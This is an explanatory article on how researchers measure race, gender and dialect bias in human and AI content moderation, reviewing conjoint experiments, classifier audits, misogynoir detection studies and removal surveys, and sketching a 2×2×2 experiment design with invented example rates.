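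Suppose participants choose which post is more likely to violate a hate-speech policy, and five kinds of author appear equally often. The numbers are invented.

| Author | Share of appearances in which participants chose the post |
|---|---|
| Black man | 52% |
| Black woman | 47% |
| White man | 54% |
| White woman | 51% |
| Anonymous | 46% |

Changing the author from a white man to a Black man has an AMCE of −2 points, and changing from a white woman to a Black woman has an AMCE of −4 points. The race-by-gender contrast is the gender gap among Black authors minus the gender gap among white authors, (52 − 47) − (54 − 51) = 2 points, which is also the first AMCE minus the second. A table that compares each group only with anonymous authors is also enough to calculate the contrast, but its margins of error apply to single gaps, so the contrast needs its own margin of error.

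The average effect of the stated author depends on the mix of features the researcher chose. If one post in seven contains a reclaimed slur, that slur supplies one-seventh of the average, however rare it is on a real platform. Effects could also cancel out if participants judged white authors more harshly for a reclaimed slur and Black authors more harshly for a generic insult. Researchers therefore learn more by calculating the contrast separately for each slur.

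### 210,000 posts and five kinds of author

*Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on 1,854 people and several multimodal models, which process images as well as text. A companion paper, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026), describes the design in more detail. Thomas Davidson also led the 2017 and 2019 studies of hate-speech datasets.

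The posts were 210,000 synthetic images resembling screenshots, one for every combination of slur, cursing, topic, author, replies and number of likes. A post could contain no slur, a generic insult, or a sexist, anti-white, homophobic, racist or reclaimed anti-Black term. The author was either anonymous or identified by a name and profile picture as a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. Adults in the United States each saw 15 random pairs of posts beside a policy modelled on that of X (formerly Twitter) and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate it. This produced 27,810 choices.

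Davidson found that the larger, more advanced models took context into account and made decisions close to the participants'. Demographic biases and biases towards particular words remained widespread, especially among smaller models. Prompts could increase the models' sensitivity to context but could not eliminate that sensitivity.

An earlier version of *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* (Davidson, 2024) covered only GPT-4o. The model's decisions about whether racist language or a reclaimed slur violated the policy depended partly on the author's race. These decisions varied less when only a name or only a picture identified the author. In a later abstract of the paper, Davidson describes GPT-4o as aligned with human judgments about marginalised groups' use of reclaimed slurs.

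A model that matched biased participants perfectly would reproduce their bias, so alignment with the participants doesn't prove fairness. To judge fairness, a reader needs the selection rate for each kind of author within each slur condition. The abstracts of the 2025 article and its preprint contain none of these rates, no race-by-gender contrast, and no mention of gender. The replication repository, *multimodal-llms-for-content-moderation-replication*, includes the analysis scripts and the cleaned data from the people and the models, so other researchers can calculate the race-by-gender contrast.

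The human data should be precise enough for an overall estimate. If the five kinds of author appeared equally often, each appeared about 11,100 times, and the race-by-gender contrast would have a margin of error of about ±1.9 points. For a single slur, each kind of author would appear about 1,600 times, and the margin would be about ±5 points. Both margins are approximate because they ignore that each person made 15 choices. With models, a researcher could test as many of the roughly 22 billion possible pairs of the 210,000 posts as the budget allowed.

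### Close decisions and models from 2026

In the companion paper, Davidson gave the same pairs to six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Four are from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi-VL) and two are from 2026 (Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, released in March, and Google's Gemma 4 26B, released in April). The study measures how long the models reasoned. Its main results don't include the effect of author identity on the models' choices, so they don't test identity bias in the 2026 models, but researchers could use the recorded choices to do so.

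The results do show where an effect of identity is most likely to appear. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to choose and the models used between 51% and 306% more reasoning text. When one post contained a much more offensive term than the other, both chose quickly, and nearly always chose the post with the worse term. The models agreed with the human participant on 84% to 97% of the pairs with the widest gap in offensiveness. Agreement fell to between 51% and 63% on the pairs that each model reasoned about longest, and a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. (Only one person judged each pair, so the low agreement could come from disagreement among people as well as from errors by the models.)

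Three raters coded 200 of Gemini's summaries of its own reasoning. When the slurs were the same, the summaries mentioned the topic, the replies and the likes more often. They also mentioned the users' race more often, although this result was borderline significant (p = 0.050). In some comparisons with the reclaimed slur, Gemini noted that the word has a different meaning in African American English and chose the white user's post. Such summaries can leave out what determined a decision, so they are weaker evidence than the choices.

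If identity matters mainly when two posts are otherwise similar, an average over all pairs will understate its importance in those close cases. With seven equally common slur conditions, about one pair in seven has the same condition in both posts. If the author effect were 14 points in those pairs and zero in the rest, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) would be only 2 points. The 14-point effect would matter more to a platform that sends its close cases to a model.

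### What a choice between two posts leaves out

A forced choice shows how a moderator ranks posts, but it can't provide a false positive rate. Suppose a moderator privately scores pairs of harmless posts for severity out of 100, always giving the Black author's post a 2 and the other post a 1. The moderator would choose the Black author's post every time, which is the largest effect possible, yet a platform that removes posts scoring above 50 would keep both. Another moderator might wrongly remove half of everyone's harmless posts and show no effect of identity.

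Davidson defends the format by arguing that moderators often have to decide which posts to deal with first. That is a good reason to use it to study queues, where a group whose posts always rank slightly higher will face more reviews, but the format doesn't help with studying wrongful removals. A study could measure both by asking participants which post is worse and whether each one violates the policy.

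The experiment also has too few harmless posts for a precise test. Both posts lacked a slur or insult in only about one pair in 49, or roughly 570 of the human choices. Each kind of author would appear in these pairs about 230 times. That gives the race-by-gender contrast a margin of error of around ±13 points, so the experiment could miss even a large bias against Black men's harmless posts.

Davidson did not vary dialect, so the experiment can't show whether a Black man's name matters more beside a post in AAE than beside one in SAE. It also can't separate a reaction to the author's race from the effect of dialect when the author's race isn't shown, as is the case for most text classifiers. The synthetic posts were somewhat longer than tweets from an existing hate-speech dataset, with longer words and a slightly higher reading level.

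Besides race and gender, a name and a face can signal a person's age, apparent income or expression. The repository doesn't store the post images, but its notebooks can generate versions without faces and versions without names, which help separate the two cues. The 2025 article reports that some models responded especially strongly to visual cues. An effect of the face alone might come from the particular photographs, so the number of different faces in each group matters as well as the number of choices.

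### Bias or correct use of the policy

The policy that participants read refers to people who are "historically marginalized". Someone who treated an anti-white slur as less serious than an anti-Black one may have been applying the policy as written. Someone who chose a white author's post containing a slur over a Black author's identical post may have correctly distinguished an insult from a friendly use of a reclaimed slur. An effect of the author's race can therefore reflect mistakes, correct decisions or both, and the AMCE doesn't separate them.

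The race-by-gender contrast is easier to interpret here than the race gap, because an exception for Black people who reclaim an anti-Black slur covers Black women and Black men alike. If participants flagged Black men for the reclaimed slur 5 points more often than Black women, with no gender gap among white authors, the exception could not justify that difference. Participants who thought the policy also protected women might be more lenient towards women, but if they were equally lenient towards Black and white women, the effect would cancel out of the contrast. However, if readers believe the word is more common as a form of address among men, its meaning depends on gender too, and the researcher must argue about what the word means before calling the contrast bias.

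Posts without any slur offer the clearest test, because any consistent effect of identity there would be hard to defend.

### Whether moderators should consider who wrote a post

Under counterfactual fairness, changing only a sensitive trait such as race should not change a decision. By that standard, every effect of author identity in a conjoint experiment is a fault. The opposing view is that fair treatment sometimes requires different decisions because the same words can have different effects depending on who writes them.

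The argument for considering identity is strongest for reclaimed slurs. A moderator who can't see the author has to apply one rule to both friendly and insulting uses of a word, and will either delete friendly posts or leave insults up. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) makes this case for gender-queer authors. Language models wrongly flagged many of their uses of reclaimed slurs, although a post is normally much less likely to be harmful when such an author wrote it. The paper recommends looking beyond the slur to clues in the text and involving members of marginalised groups in checking moderation rules. Davidson likewise suggests that Gemini's sensitivity to the user's identity might prevent a common type of false positive.

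The main argument against relying on the author's identity is that it is a crude substitute for meaning. Belonging to a group doesn't make every use of its slur friendly, and people in the group disagree about which uses are. Chance and colleagues found that annotators' decisions to report a text were associated with whether the slur was derogatory and whether the author aimed it at themselves. The importance of authorship also varied by slur, which a single rule would miss. Annotators were more likely to change their decision depending on whether the author was Black when a text discussed the n-word, but the author's group made a change less likely when a text discussed the homophobic slur.

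Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, take a position between the two. They want a model to refuse a malicious request whichever group it comes from, but they don't want it to interpret identical remarks identically, because social meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. When there is little evidence, they want the model to express uncertainty. They object to models that treat a demographic label as evidence of harm without considering the rest of the exchange.

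A rule that depends on the author's race is also hard to apply, because platforms rarely know their users' race and a user can claim any identity. A system designed to remove racial bias by guessing race from photographs could create an intersectional bias. Suppose Black men and Black women each write 500 friendly posts with a reclaimed slur, and the system allows a post only if it recognises the author as Black. If it recognises 95% of the men and 85% of the women, it will delete 25 of the men's posts and 75 of the women's. That is still far better than deleting all 1,000, but the women lose three times as many posts as the men. People who post anonymously would not benefit from the rule.

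Identity therefore seems most useful as one clue among several for a short list of words whose meaning depends on the speaker. A general instruction to consider who the author is encourages the model to apply stereotypes to every post, including those whose meaning doesn't depend on identity. The policy in Davidson's experiment applied to all seven slur conditions, so the data could show whether people and models used identity only for the reclaimed slur.

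### Swapping the speaker and listener of a joke

Kim, Son and colleagues tested five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok) by swapping the teller and listener of a joke. In the part closest to moderation, the model read a sentence such as "[Speaker] says to [Listener]" followed by a joke, and labelled the speaker's intent benign, malicious or uncertain. The researchers had removed any joke that mentioned an identity, leaving 400.

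On average, the models judged 39.2% of the jokes malicious when a white person told them to a Black person and 25.6% when the roles were reversed. The gap was wider for jokes about a third group. The models judged jokes about Chinese people malicious 73.1% of the time with a white speaker and a Black listener, and 44.3% of the time with the roles reversed. Since each swap changes both speaker and listener, the results can't show which of the two affected the models' judgments. Separating them would require replacing the Black speaker or the Black listener with a white one while keeping the other person the same.

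An appendix reports a smaller experiment on combinations of race and sex, using 100 jokes and two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. The four identities formed 12 combinations of speaker and listener. Claude judged white speakers more malicious than Black speakers by 18.0 points among men and 11.3 points among women, an interaction of 6.7 points. It also judged men 5.0 points more malicious than women overall, which works out to a gap of about 8.4 points among white speakers and 1.7 among Black speakers. Being male therefore made less difference for Black speakers, a contrast of −6.7 points in the form used for the datasets. In the Founta dataset, it made more difference for AAE posts (a contrast of +16.0).

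Kim, Son and colleagues call the interaction significant, but the appendix gives no cell sizes, confidence interval or test for it. If each speaker's rate was around 35% and came from 300 independent judgments (100 jokes told to each of three listeners), the margin of error for the interaction would be about ±11 points. Using the same jokes for every speaker could make the true margin smaller. Readers also can't calculate the ratio of ratios without the four rates, though it would point in the same direction unless Claude called Black women's jokes malicious less than about 3% of the time.

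The listeners were unbalanced as well. No speaker addressed someone of the same race and sex, so white speakers had two Black listeners and one white listener, and Black speakers had the reverse. If the published gaps average over all three listeners, part of the racial gap may come from the listener's race. This affects the interaction less, because additive listener effects would cancel out of it.

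The appendix does give scores for each pair of identities. "Malicious" counts as 1, "uncertain" as 0 and "benign" as −1, and the pair's score is the average when the first person tells the jokes to the second minus the average when the roles are reversed. A positive score means the first person seemed more malicious. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference.

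| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | p | GPT-4o | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man, Black woman | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.414 |
| White man, Black man | 0.42 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.841 |
| White woman, Black woman | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.11 | 0.598 |
| White woman, Black man | 0.18 | 0.342 | 0.11 | 0.598 |
| White man, white woman | 0.13 | 0.458 | 0.04 | 0.677 |
| Black man, Black woman | 0.01 | 0.781 | 0.07 | 0.412 |

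Comparing the racial difference within each sex gives a rough check on the interaction. For Claude, the difference was 0.42 between men and 0.32 between women, or 0.10 larger for men. For GPT-4o, it was 0.02 between men and 0.11 between women, or 0.09 smaller for men. Kim, Son and colleagues describe GPT-4o as nearly additive, meaning it has almost no interaction. On this check, however, the two models' interactions are similar in size and opposite in direction, a pattern noise could easily produce. Claude's racial gap is much better supported than its race-by-sex interaction.

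The same appendix also illustrates a common mistake about interactions. Claude judged wealthy women more harshly than poor men, by 0.31, and Kim, Son and colleagues call this non-additive because women generally received milder judgments. But a large effect of wealth can outweigh a small effect of sex without any interaction. The difference was 0.39 between wealthy and poor men, and 0.03 between wealthy men and wealthy women. If the effects added up, wealthy women and poor men would differ by 0.36, close to the 0.31 observed.

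Another part of the main study gave each speaker and listener ten traits at once, including race, sex, religion, age and wealth. Some models, but not all, judged jokes more strictly with these full profiles than with a single trait. Because all ten traits changed together, this comparison can't isolate an interaction between race and sex either.

Even if Claude's interaction is real, its direction doesn't contradict the older dataset results. The crowdworkers who labelled the Founta tweets saw no stated identities, and the tweets assigned to AAE men contained different words from the others, so vocabulary and keyword sampling could have contributed to that pattern. They could not have contributed to Claude's, because Claude saw identical jokes with the speaker's race and sex stated. The prompt also named a listener, and the models generally judged speakers from more privileged groups more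 harshly when they addressed listeners from less privileged ones. A model could follow that pattern for stated identities and still penalise the wording of AAE posts, as Törnberg's results suggest newer models do.

Judging a joke's intent is also a different task from classifying hate speech, because a person can tell a harmless joke out of spite or repeat a hateful one without meaning harm. The jokes in the smaller experiment did not mention any social group, so an accurate classifier would rarely label them hate speech, whoever told them. Claude had no moderation policy to apply and had to infer a motive from a single sentence. The models could answer "uncertain" but seldom did, so some of the gap may come from guesses that a moderation system would never act on.

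## Checking missed abuse and removed posts

A platform whose classifier scores Black women's writing fairly may still leave up abuse aimed at them, or take down their posts for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Researchers have studied both problems but have rarely reported separate figures for Black women, Black men and white women.

### Misogynoir

Misogynoir, a word Moya Bailey coined in 2008, is hostility towards Black women in particular. It covers stereotypes that white women and Black men do not face in the same form, such as the "angry Black woman". Someone who answers a Black woman's complaint about racism with "calm down" may be using that stereotype without mentioning race or gender.

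A system that learned to detect racism and sexism separately could miss such a reply. Suppose a platform has one detector for each and flags a post if either score exceeds 0.5. A post with weak signs of both might score 0.4 on each and stay up. If the scores were accurate and independent probabilities, the chance that the post was racist, sexist or both would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%, so a system that combined them would flag it. Combining scores wouldn't help with "calm down", which both detectors would score near zero. A system needs labelled examples of misogynoir to catch that, and probably the conversation around the post.

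### Replies to four Black women in tech

Kwarteng, Coppolino Perfumi and colleagues (2022), in *Misogynoir*, tested HateSonar, a logistic regression trained on the Davidson dataset, and Perspective on Twitter reactions to four Black women who had described misogynoir at technology companies, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. They labelled 162 tweets as misogynoir and 2,976 as supportive, leaving out unclear cases. They counted a score of at least 0.5 as a flag.

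| | HateSonar | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Misogynoir tweets flagged | 30 of 162 (19%) | 53 of 162 (33%) |
| Supportive tweets flagged | 241 of 2,976 (8%) | 480 of 2,976 (16%) |
| Share of flagged tweets that were misogynoir | 11% | 10% |

HateSonar missed 81% of the misogynoir, and Perspective missed 67%. About nine in ten of the tweets they flagged were supportive, largely because supportive tweets were common in the data. In a sample with 150 tweets of each kind, about two-thirds of the tweets each tool flagged were misogynoir.

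Both tools depended heavily on explicit words. Perspective scored "stop with the angry black woman bullshit" at 0.95, but the tools missed "you got fired get over it". Perspective also flagged 29% of the supportive tweets in which people shared their own experiences of misogynoir, compared with 10% of those that simply thanked the women. A lower threshold would catch more misogynoir, but it would also wrongly flag many more supportive tweets, which far outnumber the misogynoir in this dataset. Each extra percentage point flagged would add about 30 wrongful flags among supportive tweets, but fewer than two correct flags among misogynoir tweets.

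Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and missed abuse both happen because a system judges a message by its vocabulary and not by what it does. They acknowledge that most evidence for the two errors comes from different populations. The tweets about these four women are a useful addition because both errors occur in the same conversations.

The miss rates need to be read with some caution, though. Kwarteng and colleagues checked each tweet's context before labelling it, and one of their examples of misogynoir is just the word "wow!", which no program could reliably recognise as hostile from the text alone. Other tweets in the set are dismissive but wouldn't count as hate speech under many definitions, so part of the 67% reflects a disagreement about what the tool should catch.

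The study also has no comparison group. If Perspective missed 67% of similar replies to white women who had reported sexism and to Black men who had reported racism as well, it would be generally bad at detecting subtle hostility, with no sign of an intersectional effect.

Evidence that misogynoir is common online also doesn't establish that classifiers miss it. Glitch's *Digital Misogynoir Report* analysed one million posts from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Gab and 4chan, and the campaign group says misogynoir was prevalent on all five. Glitch's *How Ofcom can improve Black women and girls’ safety online* attributes part of the problem to detection efforts that concentrate on slurs and explicit hate, which fits the results from HateSonar and Perspective. But a hostile post may still be online because a classifier missed it, because a moderator hadn't reached it yet or because the platform's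 rules allowed it.

### Commercial services that flag too much and too little

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared target groups in *Lost in Moderation*, using four datasets to send about five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. The table gives the services' error rates on two of the datasets: ToxiGen, which contains mostly machine-written hate without slurs, and HateXplain, where the hate is more explicit.

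| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

(OpenAI's miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably an error. The paper gives its accuracy as 70.3%, which would mean a miss rate of about 54% if half the texts were hateful.)

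Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless texts in HateXplain. Changing its threshold would reduce one problem and worsen the other. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "black" or "gay". That reliance would lead the services to flag harmless posts about those groups and miss hostile replies that name no group, like many of those sent to the four women in tech.

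The audit covered eight target groups, including women and Black people, but no combination of the two. For each group, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how often a service scored a hateful text above a harmless one, where 50% is no better than chance. On Civil Comments, their largest dataset, Amazon reached 95% for women and 86% for Black people, and Perspective reached 94% and 87%. Four of the five services did worse for Black people than for women on this dataset, and their results for Black people were their lowest or second-lowest for any group. The text of the paper nevertheless ranks Black people second only to women for accuracy.

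Neither figure shows how well the services handle abuse of Black women. If 5% of the texts about women were about Black women, a service could misclassify all of those and still score well for women overall. Hartmann and colleagues leave intersectional analysis to future work.

### The same sentence about 125 groups

Natural texts about different groups also differ in wording, so one group may receive abuse that is harder to detect. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) removed that difference with a full factorial design, which includes every combination of the features it varies. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and most also included a call to act against the group. This gave 7,668 hateful sentences per group, or 958,500 in total. Another 378,750 sentences were positive or neutral.

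They ran the sentences through seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models and Perspective. Hateful sentences about Christians scored an average of 0.970 with Mistral's moderation service and 0.588 with Perspective. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. A group's protection can therefore depend heavily on which system a platform uses.

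For each group and system except Perspective, Fasching and Lelkes also estimated the score at which the system became more likely than not to flag a sentence. OpenAI's moderation service had a threshold of about 0.40 for every group, and Mistral's had one of about 0.63. The language models' thresholds varied. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asian people and over 0.6 for sentences with anti-Black slurs. For the most severe of those slurs, the thresholds of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were close to zero.

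These differences are less alarming than they look. The prompt told each language model to answer "T" or "F" and then give a number from 1 to 10. Because the model chose the label before it wrote the score, the threshold describes how the labels and scores relate, not a cut-off that the model applied. One step on the ten-point scale equals 0.11, more than the difference between 0.4 and 0.5. Claude's average score for the most severe slur was the maximum, 1.0, so there were hardly any lower-scoring sentences to estimate a threshold from. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs. The share of sentences that each system failed to flag would be more informative for the people under attack.

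None of the groups named in the paper combines race and gender. "Women", "men", "blacks" and "whites" are separate entries, and Fasching and Lelkes mask the slurs on the list. The 1.3 million sentences therefore can't be used to test whether race and gender interact in missed abuse. Adding Black women, Black men, white women and white men would have required 30,672 more hateful sentences, about 3% of the total.

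A more recent study, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), considered women as a single group. It tested four language models, each with a balanced accuracy above 95% (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements). Two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model's explanations suggest that it often missed these statements because it did not treat women as a protected group. In 22 of the 30 templates it missed, it treated the statement about women as personal dislike or as an attack on an individual, although it recognised other targets as protected groups.

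This makes the direction of an intersectional effect hard to predict. Adding "Black" to a statement about women might help a model recognise a protected group and so catch a larger share of explicit hate against Black women than against women in general. It would not help the model catch an abusive reply such as "you got fired get over it", which mentions no group.

### Who reports losing posts and accounts

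Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). They asked whether, in the past year, respondents had lost content or an account on social media "for reasons you disagreed with". Sixteen percent of Black respondents and 10% of white respondents had lost an account. With gender, age, politics and other traits held constant, Black respondents' odds of losing an account were 2.5 times those of white respondents (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.2). Their odds of losing content were 1.4 times as high, but the interval (0.99 to 2.06) just includes no difference. Women and men reported losing accounts and content at similar rates.

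The analysis had separate terms for race and gender but no interaction between them, so it assumed that being Black multiplied the odds by the same amount for women as for men. The sample was also too small to test that assumption well. If half of the 250 Black respondents and half of the 535 white respondents were women, the estimate of how much the racial gap in lost accounts differs between women and men would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, larger than the overall 6-point racial gap.

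A second survey asked people about their removed posts. Eleven of the 100 Black participants described losing posts about racism or racial justice, compared with two of the 107 other participants, who were conservative or transgender. This resembles the pattern in the Twitter data, where the tools often flagged people for describing misogynoir.

Some reports focus on women of colour or on Black women. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Algorithmic misogynoir in content moderation practice* (2021) applies the idea of misogynoir to moderation. Salty (2021), an online newsletter, describes disproportionate removals on Instagram among marginalised groups. Haimson and colleagues cite a report that women of colour experienced more censorship than the general population. Without a figure for men of colour, that comparison can't show an interaction between race and gender.

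### Why removals do not isolate the classifier

Usually, a classifier or another user flags a post, and then a person or a program decides whether it breaks the rules. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless posts by white men and 2% of those by Black women. Users report another 1% of the men's harmless posts and, because of a harassment campaign, another 4% of the women's. If reviewers remove half of the flagged and reported posts, the men lose 1.5% of their harmless posts and the women lose 3%, even though the classifier flagged both groups at the same rate.

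Reviewers can also hide a classifier's bias. If the classifier flagged 4% of the women's posts and 2% of the men's, and users reported none, careful reviewers might remove a quarter of the women's flagged posts and half of the men's. Both groups would then lose 1% of their posts.

Survey respondents can't see these steps. Of the 200 people in the second survey who had lost content, 68% thought the platform had removed it, 22.5% blamed a user acting as a moderator and 13.5% were unsure (some gave more than one answer). "The platform" could mean software or an employee. Even an accurate classifier will produce unfair results if it enforces an unfair policy. *New report finds asymmetry in social media moderation favors dominant groups* (Hendrix, 2021) summarises the Brennan Center's finding that platforms often used mass takedowns against marginalised groups but gave powerful users milder penalties,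 such as warning labels.

People who post more have more chances to lose a post or an account. Suppose every post carried the same small risk of its author losing their account. If 10% of one group lost accounts, about 16% of a group that posted 65% more would lose theirs. The survey didn't adjust for how much people posted.

A high removal rate may also reflect rule-breaking. The odds of losing an account were 2.9 times as high for conservatives as for political moderates. Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, such as misinformation, while Black and transgender participants often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. That may be right, but the researchers relied on participants' descriptions and could not check the posts.

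### What platform records could settle

Platforms can separate these steps because they keep the records. Haimson and colleagues recount that Facebook researchers studied a proposed automated moderation system for Instagram in 2019 and found it was 50% more likely to disable a Black user's account than a white user's. The researchers' superiors stopped the work, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. This study comes closer to measuring the automated system than any survey does, but Haimson and colleagues give no separate figures for women and men and don't say how many of the disabled accounts had broken the rules.

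Outside researchers seldom get such data. *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022) describes the processes behind removals as largely invisible, which makes bias difficult to assess. Facebook, Instagram and X also don't make clear which models they use, Fasching says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to obtain data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues pointed out in March 2025 that this right did not extend to outside moderation services such as Perspective. The law also concerns risks within the EU, while most speakers of African American English live in the United States.

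Even complete moderation records would usually not include each poster's race. Researchers could ask volunteers to report their race and gender and let the platform release their post history. For each post, researchers would need the classifier's score, any user reports, the reviewer's decision and the rule behind it. People who know the dialect and the conversation could then judge which posts were harmless, and researchers could compare how often the classifier flagged each group's harmless posts before any reviewer saw them.

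## Designing an experiment that crosses race, gender and dialect

None of the experiments described so far varied an author's race, gender and dialect together. Thomas Davidson's conjoint experiment left out dialect. Törnberg tested names and dialects in separate experiments, and Haq and Saldías never combined a stated race with a dialect. An experiment that crossed all three would have a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Each harmless message would appear in AAE and in SAE, attributed to authors presented as Black or white and as women or men, and a model or annotator would decide whether each version breaks a policy.

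### A precedent from speech models

Two 2026 studies used a similar design on speech models, which process recordings directly and so can react to the speaker's voice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning, which generates speech in the voice of a sample recording, to produce each of 40 questions with and without hesitations in six English accents, with one male-sounding and one female-sounding voice per accent. Three models answered all 960 recordings, and a language model rated the 2,880 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

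Eastern European female voices got the least helpful answers, with an average rating of 3.15. Male voices with that accent scored 0.38 points higher. For every other accent, the gap in favour of men was at most 0.18, and female voices scored higher than male voices for the US and southern British accents. This looks like an interaction between accent and gender, but the paper reports no test of it, and accent had no significant overall effect on these ratings (p = 0.33).

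The second study, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), measured how closely each answer matched the topic of the question. For one model, answers to the Eastern European female voice scored higher than answers to the male one (0.77 against 0.65), although they were 18 words shorter on average. Which voice appears to get worse answers can depend on the measure, so an abuse-detection study should fix its main outcome in advance.

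Both studies measured the quality of responses, not abuse detection. They also used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so anything peculiar to that speaker, or to the cloning software, could be mistaken for an effect of accent or gender. A written experiment with one name per group would have the same flaw.

### Choosing and checking the messages

The messages should include real posts by AAE speakers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a study of dialect bias in housing decisions, reused 260 of the tweet pairs that Groenwold and colleagues collected, but an interaction test needs many more. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides 17,479 tweets with SAE translations by a language model. Three native AAE speakers checked whether the meaning matched in 2,000 of them, and all three gave the same answer for 91.3%. That figure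 measures agreement among the checkers, not the share of translations that were correct.

It would help to start half the messages in AAE and half in SAE, and to have AAE speakers write or correct the version in the other dialect. If rewriting tends to make messages stiffer or harsher, it would then affect both dialects.

At least five AAE speakers should judge each pair. They could answer questions like those in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), in which Black Americans rated texts for AAE features, how Black or white the writer sounded, mockery and offensiveness. They should also say whether the versions mean the same thing and whether each is harmless. If two-thirds of the pairs passed, researchers would need about 4,710 candidate pairs to keep 3,140.

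The set should include friendly swearing, complaints and quoted insults, which systems sometimes flag by mistake. Very bland messages would be a poor test because a capable model might flag none of them in any version. Researchers should select the messages using a system they don't plan to test. If they picked messages because the tested model had flagged the AAE version, they would build a dialect gap into the sample.

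Reclaimed slurs belong in a separate set. Wang and Song found that differences in over-flagging between target groups largely disappeared when they held the sentence constant. The remaining differences came from reclaimed slurs, which their test suite included only for some groups.

A matching set of hateful messages would show whether a system that flags some authors less often also misses their hate speech. These messages should attack people for a trait such as religion or disability, rather than race or gender. An attack on Black women would read differently under a Black woman's name, so the effect of the author's identity couldn't be separated from the effect of the target's.

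### Presenting the author

Names can signal race and gender, but they can also suggest age or class. Törnberg used 20 women's and 20 men's names for each racial group, and the Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older author. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, gave women and men of the same race the same surname. It used 40 first names for each race-gender group, so one odd name can't produce the whole result.

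Before the experiment, both the models and a separate group of readers should guess the race and gender suggested by each name. *The Voice Behind the Words* ran a similar check on speech models, which identified the accent correctly in only 19.4% of recordings, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. If a model can't recognise an identity cue, the absence of an effect is weak evidence about how it would treat a clearer cue. A second arm could therefore state the identity outright, as in "posted by a Black woman", though a model may recognise such a line as part of a bias test.

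Each message also needs an anonymous version and one with an uninformative description. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of how models respond to people in distress, placed "I'm [identity]" before the same post and included "student" and "teacher" to control for the effect of disclosing anything at all. With four identities and two controls in two dialects, each message has 12 versions. The controls aren't part of the interaction contrasts, but they help show whether a gap arises because the system flags one group more or another less.

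Some combinations may seem implausible. Readers may take an AAE post under a white woman's name as mockery, even though some white people grow up speaking AAE. Dropping the white AAE authors would avoid this, but researchers could no longer test how race interacts with dialect or estimate the three-way contrast. It is better to keep all eight groups, ask the checkers how believable each combination is, and repeat the analysis on the messages they find believable under every author. Suspected mockery could still affect the comparison between Black and white AAE authors. It would distort the race-by-gender contrast only if readers suspected white men and white women to different degrees.

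### The policy and the decision

The policy should define hate speech as an attack on people because of a protected trait, specify that swearing and rudeness alone don't break the rule, and require the reader to apply it equally, whoever wrote the post. Any effect of the stated author is then an error under the rule. A second arm could use a policy against abusive language in general, because the gender contrast in the Founta data shrank from 16 points to about 4 when the hateful and abusive labels were combined.

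The model or annotator should see one post at a time and answer yes or no. A forced choice between two posts can't provide a false positive rate, and it is an odd task when neither post breaks the rule. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) found that people took longest to choose between two posts when neither had an offensive term or both had anti-white language.

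If a model's answer probabilities are available, researchers should record the probability of "yes" as well as the answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using these probabilities because they are less noisy than single answers. They also show changes, such as a rise from 2% to 8%, that would rarely alter the answer.

### What each contrast would mean

Suppose a model flags harmless messages at these invented rates.

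| Stated author | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | 15% | 8% |
| Black woman | 10% | 6% |
| White man | 11% | 7% |
| White woman | 9% | 5% |

| Contrast | Calculation | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race × gender, AAE posts | (15 − 10) − (11 − 9) | 3 | Being presented as a man raises the flag rate more for Black authors than for white ones |
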